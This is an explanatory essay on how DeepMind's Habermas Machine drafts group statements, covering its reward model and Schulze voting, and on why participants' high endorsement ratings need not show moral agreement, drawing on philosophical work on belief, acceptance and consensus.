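# Endorsing an AI-drafted group statement and agreeing on a moral question

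## What is the difference between endorsing a group statement and agreeing on a moral question?

An AI-drafted group statement is a short text that an AI system writes to express what the members of a group have in common on a question. The members write down their opinions, the system combines them into a paragraph, and each member rates how far they agree with it. The best-known such system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026). In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, who on the whole preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The machine consists of language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Developers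 can train them further for a particular job, here drafting statements and predicting who will like them.

The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. Many groups started out divided, but their members still tended to rate the finished paragraphs highly. These ratings don't necessarily mean that the members came to agree on the question, though sometimes they may have. People can tick "agree" under a paragraph about a moral question for reasons that have little to do with their own answer to it.

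### Five people tick "agree"

In April and May 2023, the DeepMind researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly, and one of its nine questions concerned the size of the UK prison population. A citizens' assembly is a form of structured group deliberation in which organisers recruit ordinary people, usually so that the group resembles the wider population, and lead them through set stages of discussion. In a deliberative poll, which is another form, organisers measure the views of a representative sample before and after giving the members information and a structured discussion. The DeepMind assembly had 200 members, met for three weekly one-hour sessions, and left out the expert testimony that most citizens' assemblies include.

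Members answered on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" through "neutral" to "strongly agree". Before and after deliberating, they gave a position rating, which measured their agreement with the fixed claim that "we should be trying to reduce the number of people in prison". During the session, they also gave endorsements, which were their answers to "do you personally agree with this statement?" for the machine's paragraphs.

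Now imagine a group of five, with this (invented) paragraph in front of them:

> The UK should aim to have fewer people in prison. Courts should make more use of community sentences for less serious offences, as long as public safety comes first and violent offenders still go to prison.

All five tick "agree".

Joan arrived thinking that the country locks up too few people. An earlier draft mentioned that people on short sentences often lose their job and their home, which she had never considered, and she now thinks the prison population should fall. She will tell her husband so that evening. This is *belief change*, in which a participant comes to hold a different view of the question and the change shows outside her response to the text she had to rate.

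Martin thinks the number of prisoners is about right, and the session hasn't changed his mind. But the group has to submit a statement, and he can live with this paragraph as its position. *Acceptance* means letting a statement stand as the group's position or as a basis for action, whether or not one believes it.

Leila would like longer sentences and more prison places. She ticks "agree" because everyone had a say and the second draft took up her complaint about public safety, and she thinks a text produced that way deserves her support. This is *ratification*, a special case of acceptance in which someone accepts a statement because the process seems fair. Tessler and colleagues raise this possibility about their own participants, writing that users may endorse a statement because they take it to be the outcome of a fair deliberation, a sort of "settled disagreement", and not because it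 fits their view entirely.

Owen has no opinion about prisons, but he ticks "agree" because the paragraph sounds sensible, this is his third question of the hour, and agreeing is easiest. This is *acquiescence*, which means agreeing from habit, politeness or lack of effort, without a view that supports the answer.

Endorsing a statement because it words well what one already thought is *articulation*, and it involves no change of mind. Ruth, for example, has thought for twenty years that prison is the wrong place for petty offenders, and she endorses the statement because it puts her view better than she ever has.

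Real people will mix these reasons. Someone may be half persuaded and also tired, or may admire the process and take the other side's arguments more seriously because of it. The pure cases are still useful because they show how much people who endorse the same paragraph can differ about prisons. The group's ratings are unanimous, but on the prison question Joan and Ruth favour a reduction, Martin and Leila don't, and Owen has no view.

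The word "personally" in the item suggests that the researchers wanted answers like Joan's or Ruth's. Yet in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the Habermas Machine's goal as "common ground", a term from linguistics for propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation "without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs". They also allow for a "meta-consensus", in which participants still disagree about the content of an outcome but treat it as legitimate because the process was fair. By that description, Martin and Leila also count as successes for the system. The goal is therefore broader than the most natural reading of the item, and a high average rating could reflect either kind of success.

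### Believing something and accepting it

Philosophers have written about the kind of difference that separates Joan and Martin. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devoted a book to it, *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), and Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* quotes Cohen's definitions and builds on them. For Cohen, someone who believes a claim *p* is disposed, when the matter comes up, normally to feel it true that *p* and false that not-*p*. He describes acceptance as a policy of "deeming, positing, or postulating" the claim. A person who accepts *p* reasons from it when settling some particular question, and may do so without feeling that it is true.

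Belief and acceptance differ first in how much control a person has over them. Belief is involuntary. Alston says that if he tried to make himself believe right away that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he "wouldn't know what button to push". People can influence their beliefs indirectly, for instance by choosing what to read, but they can't believe something just because somebody has asked them to. Acceptance is an act that a person can, within limits, choose to perform or not. Alston's example is the captain of a defensive team in American football who has to guess the other side's next play. Experience suggests a run up the middle. The captain isn't sure, but the players have to line up somewhere, so he accepts that the run is coming and positions them accordingly.

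Acceptance also depends on a purpose, while belief does not. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another where it is just as relevant. Belief doesn't vary with context in this way, because someone who believes a claim is trying to be right about whether it is true. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, draw the same contrast but use "accepting" for every way of regarding a claim as true, including believing, assuming and imagining it. They argue that belief differs from the rest because people hold it to the standard of truth, whereas an assumption can be good because it is useful.

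This gives a fairly practical way to sort reasons. Suppose the organiser tells Martin that the session ends in five minutes and the group has nothing to hand in. That is a good reason to accept the paragraph, but not a reason to believe that the UK should have fewer prisoners. Evidence about short prison sentences and reoffending could be relevant to both.

Two further contrasts in Cohen's book help in interpreting a rating. Belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, whereas acceptance is all or nothing. A seven-point scale therefore suits belief reasonably well and acceptance rather badly. Martin has let the text stand, and it is hard to see how he could do that to degree six out of seven. He probably uses the scale to report something else, such as how comfortable he is. Acceptance is also more binding than belief in one respect, because people who accept a claim thereby accept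 whatever they can see follows from it, while people who believe a claim may not believe what follows. If Martin accepts, for the group's purposes, that courts should jail fewer people for minor offences, then in that setting he must also accept that some offenders who now go to prison should not.

Not all philosophers draw the line where Cohen did. Alston thinks Cohen defined belief too narrowly by identifying it with the feeling alone. He lists several other tendencies that normally come with belief: to say yes when asked whether the claim is true, to be surprised on learning that it is false, to use it as a premise, to draw conclusions from it and to act as if it were true. If he is right, ticking a box shows only one of the tendencies that make up a belief, and the easiest one to produce without the others. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* goes further, arguing that acceptance,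 though distinct from ordinary belief, rests on belief and is itself a kind of belief. This view has some merit, because Martin does believe something when he ticks "agree", for example that the paragraph will do, or that the group is better off with it than with nothing. But these beliefs are about a text and a situation, and he can hold them all without taking any view on how many people belong in prison.

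### What if moral judgments are not beliefs?

The argument so far has assumed that a person can believe "the UK should have fewer prisoners" to be true. Some philosophers deny that moral judgments work like this. Emotivists hold that a person who calls something wrong is mainly expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, and not describing a fact. If they are right, the distinction between believing the paragraph and merely accepting it might seem to disappear, because everybody in the room would only be expressing some kind of favour.

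Endorsing a group statement is different from agreeing on a moral question, and the work of the American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979), a central figure in emotivism, shows why. Stevenson separated two kinds of disagreement. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true, and they disagree in attitude when their desires, preferences or plans cannot all be satisfied. In both cases, at least one of them must want the difference resolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes the example of a union and a company in dispute over wages. The two sides may disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen or what the company can afford, but they also disagree in attitude, since the union is for higher wages and the company is against them. Stevenson held that moral disputes almost always contain both kinds, and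 that disagreement in attitude is what makes them moral and determines when they are over. As a summary of his argument from Oxford University Press explains, people can agree on all the facts and still have an ethical dispute.

In the prison group, Joan and Leila might come to agree on every figure about costs and reoffending, and Leila might still want burglars to serve longer because she thinks they deserve it. An emotivist would say that Joan went from opposing a smaller prison population to favouring it during the session. Leila still opposes it, but she has come to favour the group's paragraph, or the procedure that produced it. These attitudes have different objects, and a person can have one without the other. So a theory that replaces moral beliefs with moral attitudes still distinguishes changing one's attitude to prisons from tolerating a sentence about them.

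Stevenson also illustrated how one outward act can have either of two causes. A chess expert, playing a novice, makes a weak opening move. He may believe the move is strong, or he may know it is weak and want to be kind. If we imagine changing his wish to win while keeping his beliefs fixed, or the reverse, the two explanations predict different games. A similar test would separate Leila from Joan. If the same paragraph had come from a government minister, with no group and no second draft, Joan would presumably still favour it and Leila would not.

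Stevenson counts people as disagreeing only while someone wants the difference settled, so a disagreement can end either because their attitudes come to match or because everyone stops caring that they differ. By that standard, five people who had grown sick of discussing prisons would no longer disagree about them. That may be a fair description of how many quarrels end, but it is too weak a test of whether a group agrees on a moral question, because it would count Owen as agreeing.

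### Whether the reasons have to match

Joan and Ruth now both think the prison population should fall, but suppose their reasons differ. Joan thinks short sentences make people more likely to reoffend. Ruth thinks it is wrong for the state to imprison someone for shoplifting, whatever the effect on reoffending. Do they agree?

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992, in English 1996), Habermas distinguished a rationally motivated consensus, which rests on reasons that convince all the parties in the same way, from a compromise, which each party can accept for its own, different reasons. He thought compromise was the proper way to settle conflicts of interest in which no single answer is equally good for everybody, provided that the bargaining is fair. He held moral norms to a higher standard. According to his "discourse principle", a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to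 it as a participant in rational discourse, meaning a free exchange of information and reasons. A tally of ratings cannot show by itself that people could agree in this way, because they may have given or refused their agreement for bad reasons.

By this standard, the prison paragraph is at best a compromise, because the people who endorsed it have no common reason for doing so. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe assesses the Habermas Machine against Habermas's own theory. Volpe accepts that AI can help deliberation, but lists "the very nature of the agreement" among the problems that an artificial generator of consensus may bring.

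Habermas (1998) also wrote that "there is no direct route from discursively achieved consensus to action", because seeing that something is right may leave a person without a strong enough motive to do it. People can therefore cooperate without being convinced, as Martin will when he goes along with the paragraph, or be convinced and then do nothing, as a sixth member might.

However, the word "compromise" tends to suggest both that the parties have different reasons and that they are not really persuaded. Zanetti (2011), writing about moral compromise in politics, has the second in mind when describing parties who settle on an option about which they are not, "in their heart of hearts, entirely convinced". This describes Martin, but not Joan and Ruth, who have different reasons and are both entirely convinced.

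Other theorists have treated cases like Joan and Ruth's as the normal form of agreement in a free society. The political philosopher John Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus" on basic constitutional principles. As the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) explains, Catholics might support principles of justice on natural law grounds, while secular humanists support the same principles on quite different grounds. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a related idea that is closer to the prison case. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) argues that law is possible among people who disagree about basic values because they rely on "incompletely theorized agreements". For example, people may all want to protect endangered species, some because they think we have obligations to nature as such, others because they care about stable ecosystems, and others because they hope obscure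 species will yield medicines.

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes three forms that such agreements take. In the first, people share a general principle but disagree about cases, as when they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. In the second, they share a mid-level principle, such as that government may not discriminate by race, but disagree about both the theory behind it and what it rules out. In the third, which interests Sunstein most, people agree on a particular outcome and a modest, low-level explanation for it, though they have no common theory or perhaps no theory at all. Here he departs from Rawls, who was more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can still agree on abstractions. Drawing on the habits of lawyers, Sunstein advises people who get stuck on an abstraction to move to something more specific.

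The prison paragraph belongs to the middle form. "Fewer people in prison" is more definite than "punishment should be just", but it leaves open who should be let off and why. Sunstein's lecture begins with a quotation from Justice Stephen Breyer explaining why the US Sentencing Commission built on past practice instead of working out a rational scheme of punishments. Breyer said the commissioners couldn't work one out because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. He suggested that anyone who doubts this rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, then compare lists with some friends. People who would never produce the same list can still agree that a particular sentence is too long.

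Whether people share their reasons for a view is a separate matter from whether they believe it. The people in Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements can believe in the outcomes they agree on. A judge may be quite certain who should win a case without knowing whether the ultimate ground is utilitarian or Kantian. Such an agreement therefore need not be mere acceptance, though it can be, since Sunstein's definition also covers judges who go along with a result because the court has to decide something.

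### A working definition

A usable definition of agreement on a moral question can be built from these distinctions. It has three parts.

To agree on a moral question, people must hold the same view, and liking the same wording is not enough. If Joan counts burglary among the "less serious offences" and Ruth does not, they may have endorsed the same sentence while supporting different policies.

To agree on the moral question, each person who endorses the group statement must also hold its view as their own. For philosophers who think moral judgments are beliefs, this means believing what the statement says. For those who follow Stevenson, it means having the attitude towards prisons, not just towards the statement.

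Finally, the view must be stable outside the session. Joan should give much the same answer next week to a differently worded question, with no group around her and no paragraph on the screen. There is no natural cutoff for how long the view must last, and she may still change her mind when she meets a new argument, but leaving the session should not be enough to change her view.

Martin and Leila fail on the second part, and so does Owen, who has no view. Joan meets it, but nobody can know whether she meets the third until somebody asks her again. Ruth passes easily if she and Joan mean the same thing by the paragraph. But agreement doesn't require persuasion. Five people like Ruth would agree fully on the question, though the machine would have changed none of their minds. It would have shown them that they already agreed, which may well be worth doing.

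A fourth part could be added to the definition, requiring that people share their reasons. The best argument for adding it is that agreement based on different reasons can break when the facts change. If a new kind of short sentence turned out to cut reoffending, Joan might want more people to serve it, and Ruth would be appalled. If they had shared a reason, they would have kept agreeing, whether or not the new facts changed their minds. Against this, Sunstein points out that hardly anyone has a complete theory of any subject. People know that slavery is wrong without knowing exactly why, and a definition looks too strict if it implies that a Christian and an atheist who both abhor slavery don't agree about it. Habermas could answer that they do agree on the norm but still lack a consensus in his sense. The dispute would then be partly about terminology and partly about what people want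 the agreement for.

The three-part definition works with either answer, but the choice affects what a researcher would need to collect. Members of the DeepMind groups wrote their opinions at the start, in about 65 words on average, and usually justified their positions. They did not write their opinions again at the end, so the procedure produced ratings of their positions from before and after, but no final written reasons to compare with the initial ones.

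## How does the Habermas Machine produce statements that people endorse?

The Habermas Machine drafts many statements, predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and shows the group the winners of a simulated election. The purpose of this kind of machine is easiest to see in a simpler system that DeepMind researchers published two years earlier.

### The forerunner

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) wanted to generate statements that small groups would approve of as much as possible. They divided 3,211 people in the UK into 746 groups and asked them questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Each participant typed an opinion. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then used these opinions to write 16 candidate statements.

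To choose among the 16, the researchers used a *reward model*, a model trained on people's choices to predict how much a given person will like a given text. Given the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate, it scored how likely that participant was to agree with the candidate. The researchers averaged the scores across the group and picked the candidate with the highest average. Because they selected for predicted agreement, someone whom the text had persuaded and someone who merely found it inoffensive would count the same if they gave it the same ratings. Bakker and colleagues stress that they did not train the model to persuade anyone of a particular view.

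An average can be high while one member objects strongly, so the researchers also tried other rules, including one that picks the candidate the least satisfied member likes best. The choice of rule made no reliable difference to the ratings, though the researchers had expected it to. One reason may be that the statements with the best average already did well among dissenters.

The system's statements received higher average agreement than those Chinchilla wrote from a prompt alone in more than 70% of head-to-head comparisons. Participants also preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time, though members had not written their opinions to win over a group.

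The results for divided groups are more relevant to the question of agreement. On about half of the rounds, members started on different sides of a fixed claim such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads". On 40.8% of these rounds, every member at least somewhat agreed with the statement the system produced. Chinchilla with only a prompt achieved this on 33.8% of them, so much of the unanimity came without any training for agreement. Bakker and colleagues remark in an appendix that "consent" may be a better word for what they measured. They treated a group as united on the fixed claim if everyone was on the same side, for or against, but for the machine's text they counted only people who agreed with it.

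The Habermas Machine tailored its statements to the opinions it was given, rather than writing ones that any group would find agreeable. To test this, the researchers left some members' opinions out of the input without telling them. Those members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less on the seven-point scale, but did not rate the writing reliably lower.

Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred the statements. The system's texts also got more top marks for quality, so participants may partly have been rewarding good writing. They may also have endorsed statements that articulated their own views. In an example that the researchers picked at random from the divided rounds, on whether the government should subsidise house prices, the "consensus" opens with a sentence in favour of subsidies. It then repeats one participant's opinion word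 for word, including a first-person remark about not wanting "a handout to the idle", although another member of the group had opposed subsidies outright.

The instructions told participants that an algorithm would combine their opinions into statements, and that they might see a mixture of its statements and real people's opinions.

### From five opinions to one statement

The Habermas Machine again used one version of Chinchilla to write and another to predict. An online explainer, *Habermas Machine*, gives their sizes as 70 billion parameters for the writer and 1.4 billion for the predictor, or reward model. The developers' main change was to replace the average with a vote. Tessler and colleagues explain that averaging relies on the questionable assumption that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared directly. It may also favour people who exaggerate.

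A round on one question took about 15 minutes. It was a form of *caucus mediation*, in which participants deal privately with the mediator rather than with each other. Each member gave a position rating and wrote an opinion of a few sentences. The generative model used these opinions to write 16 candidate statements. The reward model then used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. According to the explainer, the machine repeated this process to produce the four statements shown to the group.

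The members then each ranked the four statements themselves, and the Schulze method again determined the winner. They wrote critiques of the winning statement, still in private. The machine drafted revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and the members ranked the revisions too. Finally, they chose between the winning revision and the winning first draft, and gave their position rating again.

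The explainer describes a session on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning first draft mostly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, an idea none of the five participants had put forward. The revisions changed only minor details, and one member still dissented at the end. A system like this can evidently come up with a proposal that none of the members had suggested and most of them don't mind, as well as look for a view they already share.

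Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. Endorsement therefore depends largely on what the reward model has learned to predict and how the voting rule uses those predictions.

### What the reward model learns

To collect training data, the developers had participants rank four statements on each question. They then broke each ranking into pairs, so that someone who ranked four texts supplied six comparisons of the form "this person prefers *s* to *t*". They fitted these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical formula for turning comparisons into scores. For a given person and question, each text *s* gets a score *r*(*s*), and the probability that the person prefers *s* to *t* is

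> P(*s* over *t*) = exp(*r*(*s*)) / [exp(*r*(*s*)) + exp(*r*(*t*))]

If one text scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person will prefer the first. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Scores of −5 and −6 give the same 73%, because only the gap between two scores matters. The scores therefore have no zero point that separates texts the person agrees with from texts the person rejects. Someone who loves both texts and someone who hates both supply identical training data if they make the same choice.

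The comparisons also don't record why a person made a choice. Suppose Ruth and Leila, from the imaginary prison group, both rank the paragraph about community sentences above a draft that leaves out public safety, Ruth for its wording and Leila because somebody listened to her. From these choices, the reward model learns which text each woman prefers, but not whether she believes what it says.

The forerunner's training had the same limitation. It started from agreement ratings, but Bakker and colleagues turned those into pairs as well. A participant who rated two texts 7 and 5 supplied the same kind of comparison as one who rated them 3 and 1, although the second participant disagreed with both.

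The developers trained the writing model to imitate statements that participants had rated highly for quality, on average above 5 out of 7. So one component learned from judgments of quality and the other from relative liking, and neither learned from changes in position ratings. The machine could still change minds, because a text that persuades people will presumably win more comparisons than one that doesn't, and training will then favour texts like it. But training will equally favour a text that wins because it offends nobody.

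The small reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that the researchers prompted without further training. Tessler and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reward model's specialised training. They also call the Chinchilla model "dated", and Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so the result is poor evidence about what today's general-purpose models could do.

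Prediction errors matter because the machine discards most candidate statements before any human sees them. If the reward model is worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their view into words, those people have less influence on which drafts it keeps. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds a related demand throughout the critical literature. Critics want participants to be able to trace and contest how the system represents them, and they don't accept high endorsement as a substitute.

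### A five-person election

The voting rule has its own effect on the kind of statement that wins. Suppose the prison group has three drafts to choose from:

- Draft A would cut the prison population sharply and abolish short sentences.
- Draft B would keep sentencing as it is and build more prison places.
- Draft C would make more use of community sentences for less serious offences, as long as violent offenders still go to prison.

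Joan and Ruth rank them A, C, B. Martin and Leila rank them B, C, A. Owen, who has no opinion about prisons but thinks C sounds sensible, ranks them C, A, B.

The Schulze method compares the drafts two at a time. Martin, Leila and Owen prefer C to A, and Joan, Ruth and Owen prefer C to B, so C wins both contests three to two. The method always elects a draft that beats every rival in this way, so C becomes the group's statement. Only Owen, whose vote decides both contests, put C first. If only first choices counted, A and B would tie with two votes each, and C would come last with one.

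Sometimes no draft beats all the others, because one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. The method then also considers indirect wins. If A beats B and B beats C, A has a chain of wins leading to C, and the chain is as strong as its narrowest win. A ranks above C if A's strongest chain to C is stronger than C's strongest chain to A.

The explainer *Habermas Machine* gives two reasons why the developers chose this rule. The rule is fairly robust against strategic voting, and adding near-copies of a candidate does not change which of the other candidates can win. The second property is useful when one language model has written all 16 candidates, since many may differ by only a few words.

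In this election, the method picked the draft that most members could tolerate, over drafts that some of them actually wanted. Often that is just what a mediator should do. But rankings don't show how tolerable the winner is. Here is one set of ratings, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree", that would produce exactly the rankings above:

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
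| Joan | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Ruth | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Martin | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Leila | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Owen | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

C wins the vote even though four of the five somewhat disagree with it and it has the lowest average of the three. Under the forerunner's rule, A would have won if the predicted scores had matched these ratings. If Joan, Ruth, Martin and Leila had all given C a 6, the rankings would have been the same, but C would have been a popular choice. This is an extreme case, and 16 candidates will usually include something that people like better. Still, winning the election doesn't guarantee that anyone agrees with the text, so the researchers had to ask about that separately.

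### What the participants rated

Participants answered the endorsement item, "do you personally agree with this statement?", on a seven-point scale. Because the scale has a midpoint, a participant can reject every statement on offer, which a ranking does not allow.

Participants give a single rating to the whole paragraph. Someone who likes two sentences and dislikes the third has to strike a balance, and the rating doesn't show which sentence they disliked. It also doesn't show whether they held the view before reading the statement, or would hold it if the same words came from somebody else. If the wording is vague, it also matters what participants take the words to mean, which the rating doesn't capture.

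Ratings of this kind are also noisy. Bakker and colleagues had each participant rate every statement twice, and discarded the ratings of people whose two sets of answers differed too much. In the evaluation experiments, this removed 31% of participants, whom the researchers suspected of not paying attention. The check is sensible, but it catches only inconsistent answers, so someone who ticks "agree" for every statement both times would still pass.

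### Against human mediators

The best-known result comes from Tessler and colleagues' comparison of the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. According to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*, each group had six people, and the researchers picked one at random to act as mediator. The human mediator and the machine both wrote statements for the other five, who compared and rated them.

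Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's in 56% of their choices, which some later accounts misreport as 56% of participants. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, with an odds ratio of 1.36. This means, roughly, that the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were 1.36 times as high for the machine's statements. If half of the ratings for human statements were "agree" or better, about 58% of the ratings for the machine's statements would be.

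That advantage is real but modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants who were given the role by chance. A professional mediator might have done better. The machine took seconds, while the humans took several minutes, and Tessler and colleagues say the system's main promise is in saving time and handling larger groups fairly, not in outdoing human mediators.

Data Phoenix reports that participants preferred the machine's statements even when the researchers controlled for length, which suggests that they were not simply mistaking longer statements for more thorough ones.

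The researchers also asked people outside the groups to rate the statements. These raters scored the machine's statements higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). They had written none of the opinions and had no reason to feel grateful for being heard, so their ratings suggest that some of the advantage lay in the text itself. This makes it more likely that good writing helped to raise endorsement. That explanation is compatible with both articulation and acceptance, and doesn't require that anyone changed their mind.

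The overall pattern also held in the virtual citizens' assembly, whose members were recruited to match the UK population. Most other participants came from an online research platform. People over 65 were under-represented among those whose choices trained the system, but Tessler and colleagues report that it worked equally well for the representative group. All of these results date from 2023 and come from small groups of people who were paid to discuss policy, and their discussions had no practical consequences.

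### Why people preferred the revisions

In their final choice, participants preferred the winning revision to the winning first draft 64 to 68% of the time. This preference was stronger than their preference for the machine over the human mediators.

Participants may have liked the revised statement partly because the critiques improved it. They may also have liked it because they had spent several more minutes on it, since people tend to value things they have worked on.

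Tessler and colleagues tested whether people liked the revised statements only because they had worked on critiques. In a critique-exclusion experiment, the machine wrote revisions without some of the critiques that participants had submitted. The people whose critiques were left out had done the same work as everyone else, so the exclusion should not have mattered if the work alone explained their approval. The revised statements won more approval even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort, so what the critiques contributed to the text made a difference.

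The researchers converted opinions and statements into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measured how close each group statement was to the majority's opinions and to the minority's. By this measure, the first drafts reflected the majority and minority roughly in proportion to their size. After the critiques, the statements gave the minority more weight than its size would suggest.

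One would hope to see this from a mediator who listens to objections. It can also raise endorsement without changing anyone's position, because people who object to a draft often want something specific that a revision can add, as Leila did.

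## Did the participants' own positions move?

On average, participants' positions moved a little, mostly towards the rest of the group. The evidence is their position ratings, which suit this question better than endorsements because the wording of the claim being rated stayed fixed. Leila might endorse the prison paragraph because the machine had revised it until she liked it. But if her rating of "we should be trying to reduce the number of people in prison" had risen from 2 at the start of the session to 5 at the end, better drafting could not fully explain the change.

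Participants rated the claims immediately before and after a session of about an hour, in which they normally discussed three questions. According to the explainer *Habermas Machine*, a claim could take either side of a question, for example "Voting should be compulsory" or "Voting should not be compulsory". Tessler and colleagues collected these ratings in three main cohorts, totalling 1,692 participants, 349 groups and 1,047 discussions.

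### The group agreement index

The researchers summarised each group's ratings in a *group agreement index*, which is the gap in percentage points between the shares of the group on each side of the claim, regardless of which side is larger. The index is 60 if 80% of a group agree with the claim and 20% disagree, and 0 if the group splits evenly.

The index was higher after the session than before it, by 8.6 points in the first cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third. The standard errors were all below 2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increases. The share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, with similar shifts in the other two.

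In a group of five with no neutral members, the index can only be 100 (five against none), 60 (four against one) or 20 (three against two). It rises by 40 when one person crosses the midpoint to join the larger side. An average rise of 8 could therefore come from one person crossing in one of every five discussions while nobody else moved, which is a net crossing by about one participant in 25. Neutral members count towards the size of the group but not towards either side, so the index rises by 20 when one of them joins the majority. One such move in two of every five discussions could also produce the average rise of 8.

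These numbers are small compared with the high endorsement. After the session, the members of 61.4% of the groups in the first cohort were still not all on the same side of the claim. People could evidently approve of a common statement while still disagreeing about the question it addressed.

The index measures how united a group is, not how many people changed their minds. Suppose the imaginary prison group had rated the claim about reducing the number of prisoners. At the start, Ruth agrees with it, Joan, Martin and Leila disagree, and Owen is neutral, so the index is 60 − 20 = 40. By the end, only Joan has changed her mind. Two people now agree, two disagree and Owen is still neutral, so the index is 0. Joan's change of mind has made the group look more divided because she left the majority.

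The index doesn't change when people move within a side. A two-step move from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree" leaves it the same, while a two-step move from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" can change it by 40 points. The index also stays the same if two people on opposite sides swap positions. A group could even go from 4–1 in favour of a claim to 4–1 against it, with at least three people switching sides, and still score 60.

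Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, describe a related problem with measures of how spread out opinions are. Opinions can draw together because everyone drifts towards the average while keeping their place in the order, or because some sceptics become supporters and some supporters become sceptics. We would expect the first pattern from conformity or a statistical artefact, while the second looks more like people reconsidering. To tell them apart, Goyal and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps their place and falls as people change places. They applied it to two large online deliberative polls, in which control groups answered the same survey twice without deliberating. People who deliberated changed places more than the controls did on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. A similar test of the DeepMind data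 would reveal more about individual minds than the index can.

### How much of this could be noise?

Some people give a different answer when they see the same question again, whatever happens in between. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. They had 1,173 people in the United States discuss policies such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, a control group rated a policy, watched an unrelated video for seven minutes, and rated the policy again. Of this group, 17.4% changed their answer on the seven-point scale, and 6.4% switched between being for, neutral and against.

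In groups of five, a rate of 6.4% would mean about one switch in every three groups. That is more frequent than the one crossing in every five discussions that would explain the DeepMind result, although many of the random switches would be into or out of neutral. So if a single participant crossed the midpoint, the ratings can't show whether the session caused it.

Averages over hundreds of groups are safer. If people answer just as erratically before the session as after it, about as many groups will look more united the second time as less united, so the average index should stay the same. If researchers selected only the groups that looked divided at first, they would see a misleading rise, because some of those groups were divided only by a stray answer, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The main index figures avoid this problem because they include groups that were unanimous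 from the start.

But noise can change during an hour of discussion. Imagine a group in which all five members really favour a claim, but each has a 10% chance of ticking the wrong side. All five will tick the same side 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the index will average about 80. Now suppose that thinking about the question reduces the chance of an error to 5%. They will be unanimous 77% of the time, and the index will average about 90. Apparent agreement has risen by about 10 points without anyone changing their view. In a group that really splits three against two, more careful answers would lower the index on average, because 20 is the lowest possible score for five people and errors can only raise it. The overall effect depends on the mix of groups, which nobody observes directly.

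Answers may also converge simply because people are asked twice. Goyal and colleagues found that the variance of opinions in the control groups of the two deliberative polls typically fell by 6.8% and 5.8%. In the first poll, it typically fell by 4.0% among the people who deliberated, less than among those who had only filled in the survey. Without the controls, that 4.0% fall would have looked like an effect of deliberation. The three DeepMind cohorts also need something to be compared with.

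### People who only read each other's opinions

Tessler and colleagues recruited a further 372 people in 75 groups as an opinion exposure cohort. Their session was similar, but they rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their group agreement index changed by −0.5 points, with a standard error of about 1, which is indistinguishable from no change. The researchers also tested the difference between the two cohorts' changes directly and found it statistically significant. This test was needed because a rise in only one cohort does not prove that the two differ.

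This comparison rules out several simple explanations. Both kinds of participant answered the position question twice and read what the others thought. If repetition, the passage of time or exposure to other views had been enough to raise the index, it should have risen here too. It should also have risen here if more careful answers, the possibility raised above, were enough to raise it, at least if reading and rating opinions makes people as careful as reading and rating group statements.

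The cohort does not show which part of the mediation mattered, because its members went without several parts at once. They saw no group statements, had no critique phase in which to object and see the result, and never received a text that the group had chosen as its own. Any of these could have moved people's ratings, possibly in different ways. Readers of a well-written synthesis may find an argument that nobody had put so clearly, but they also learn roughly where the group stands.

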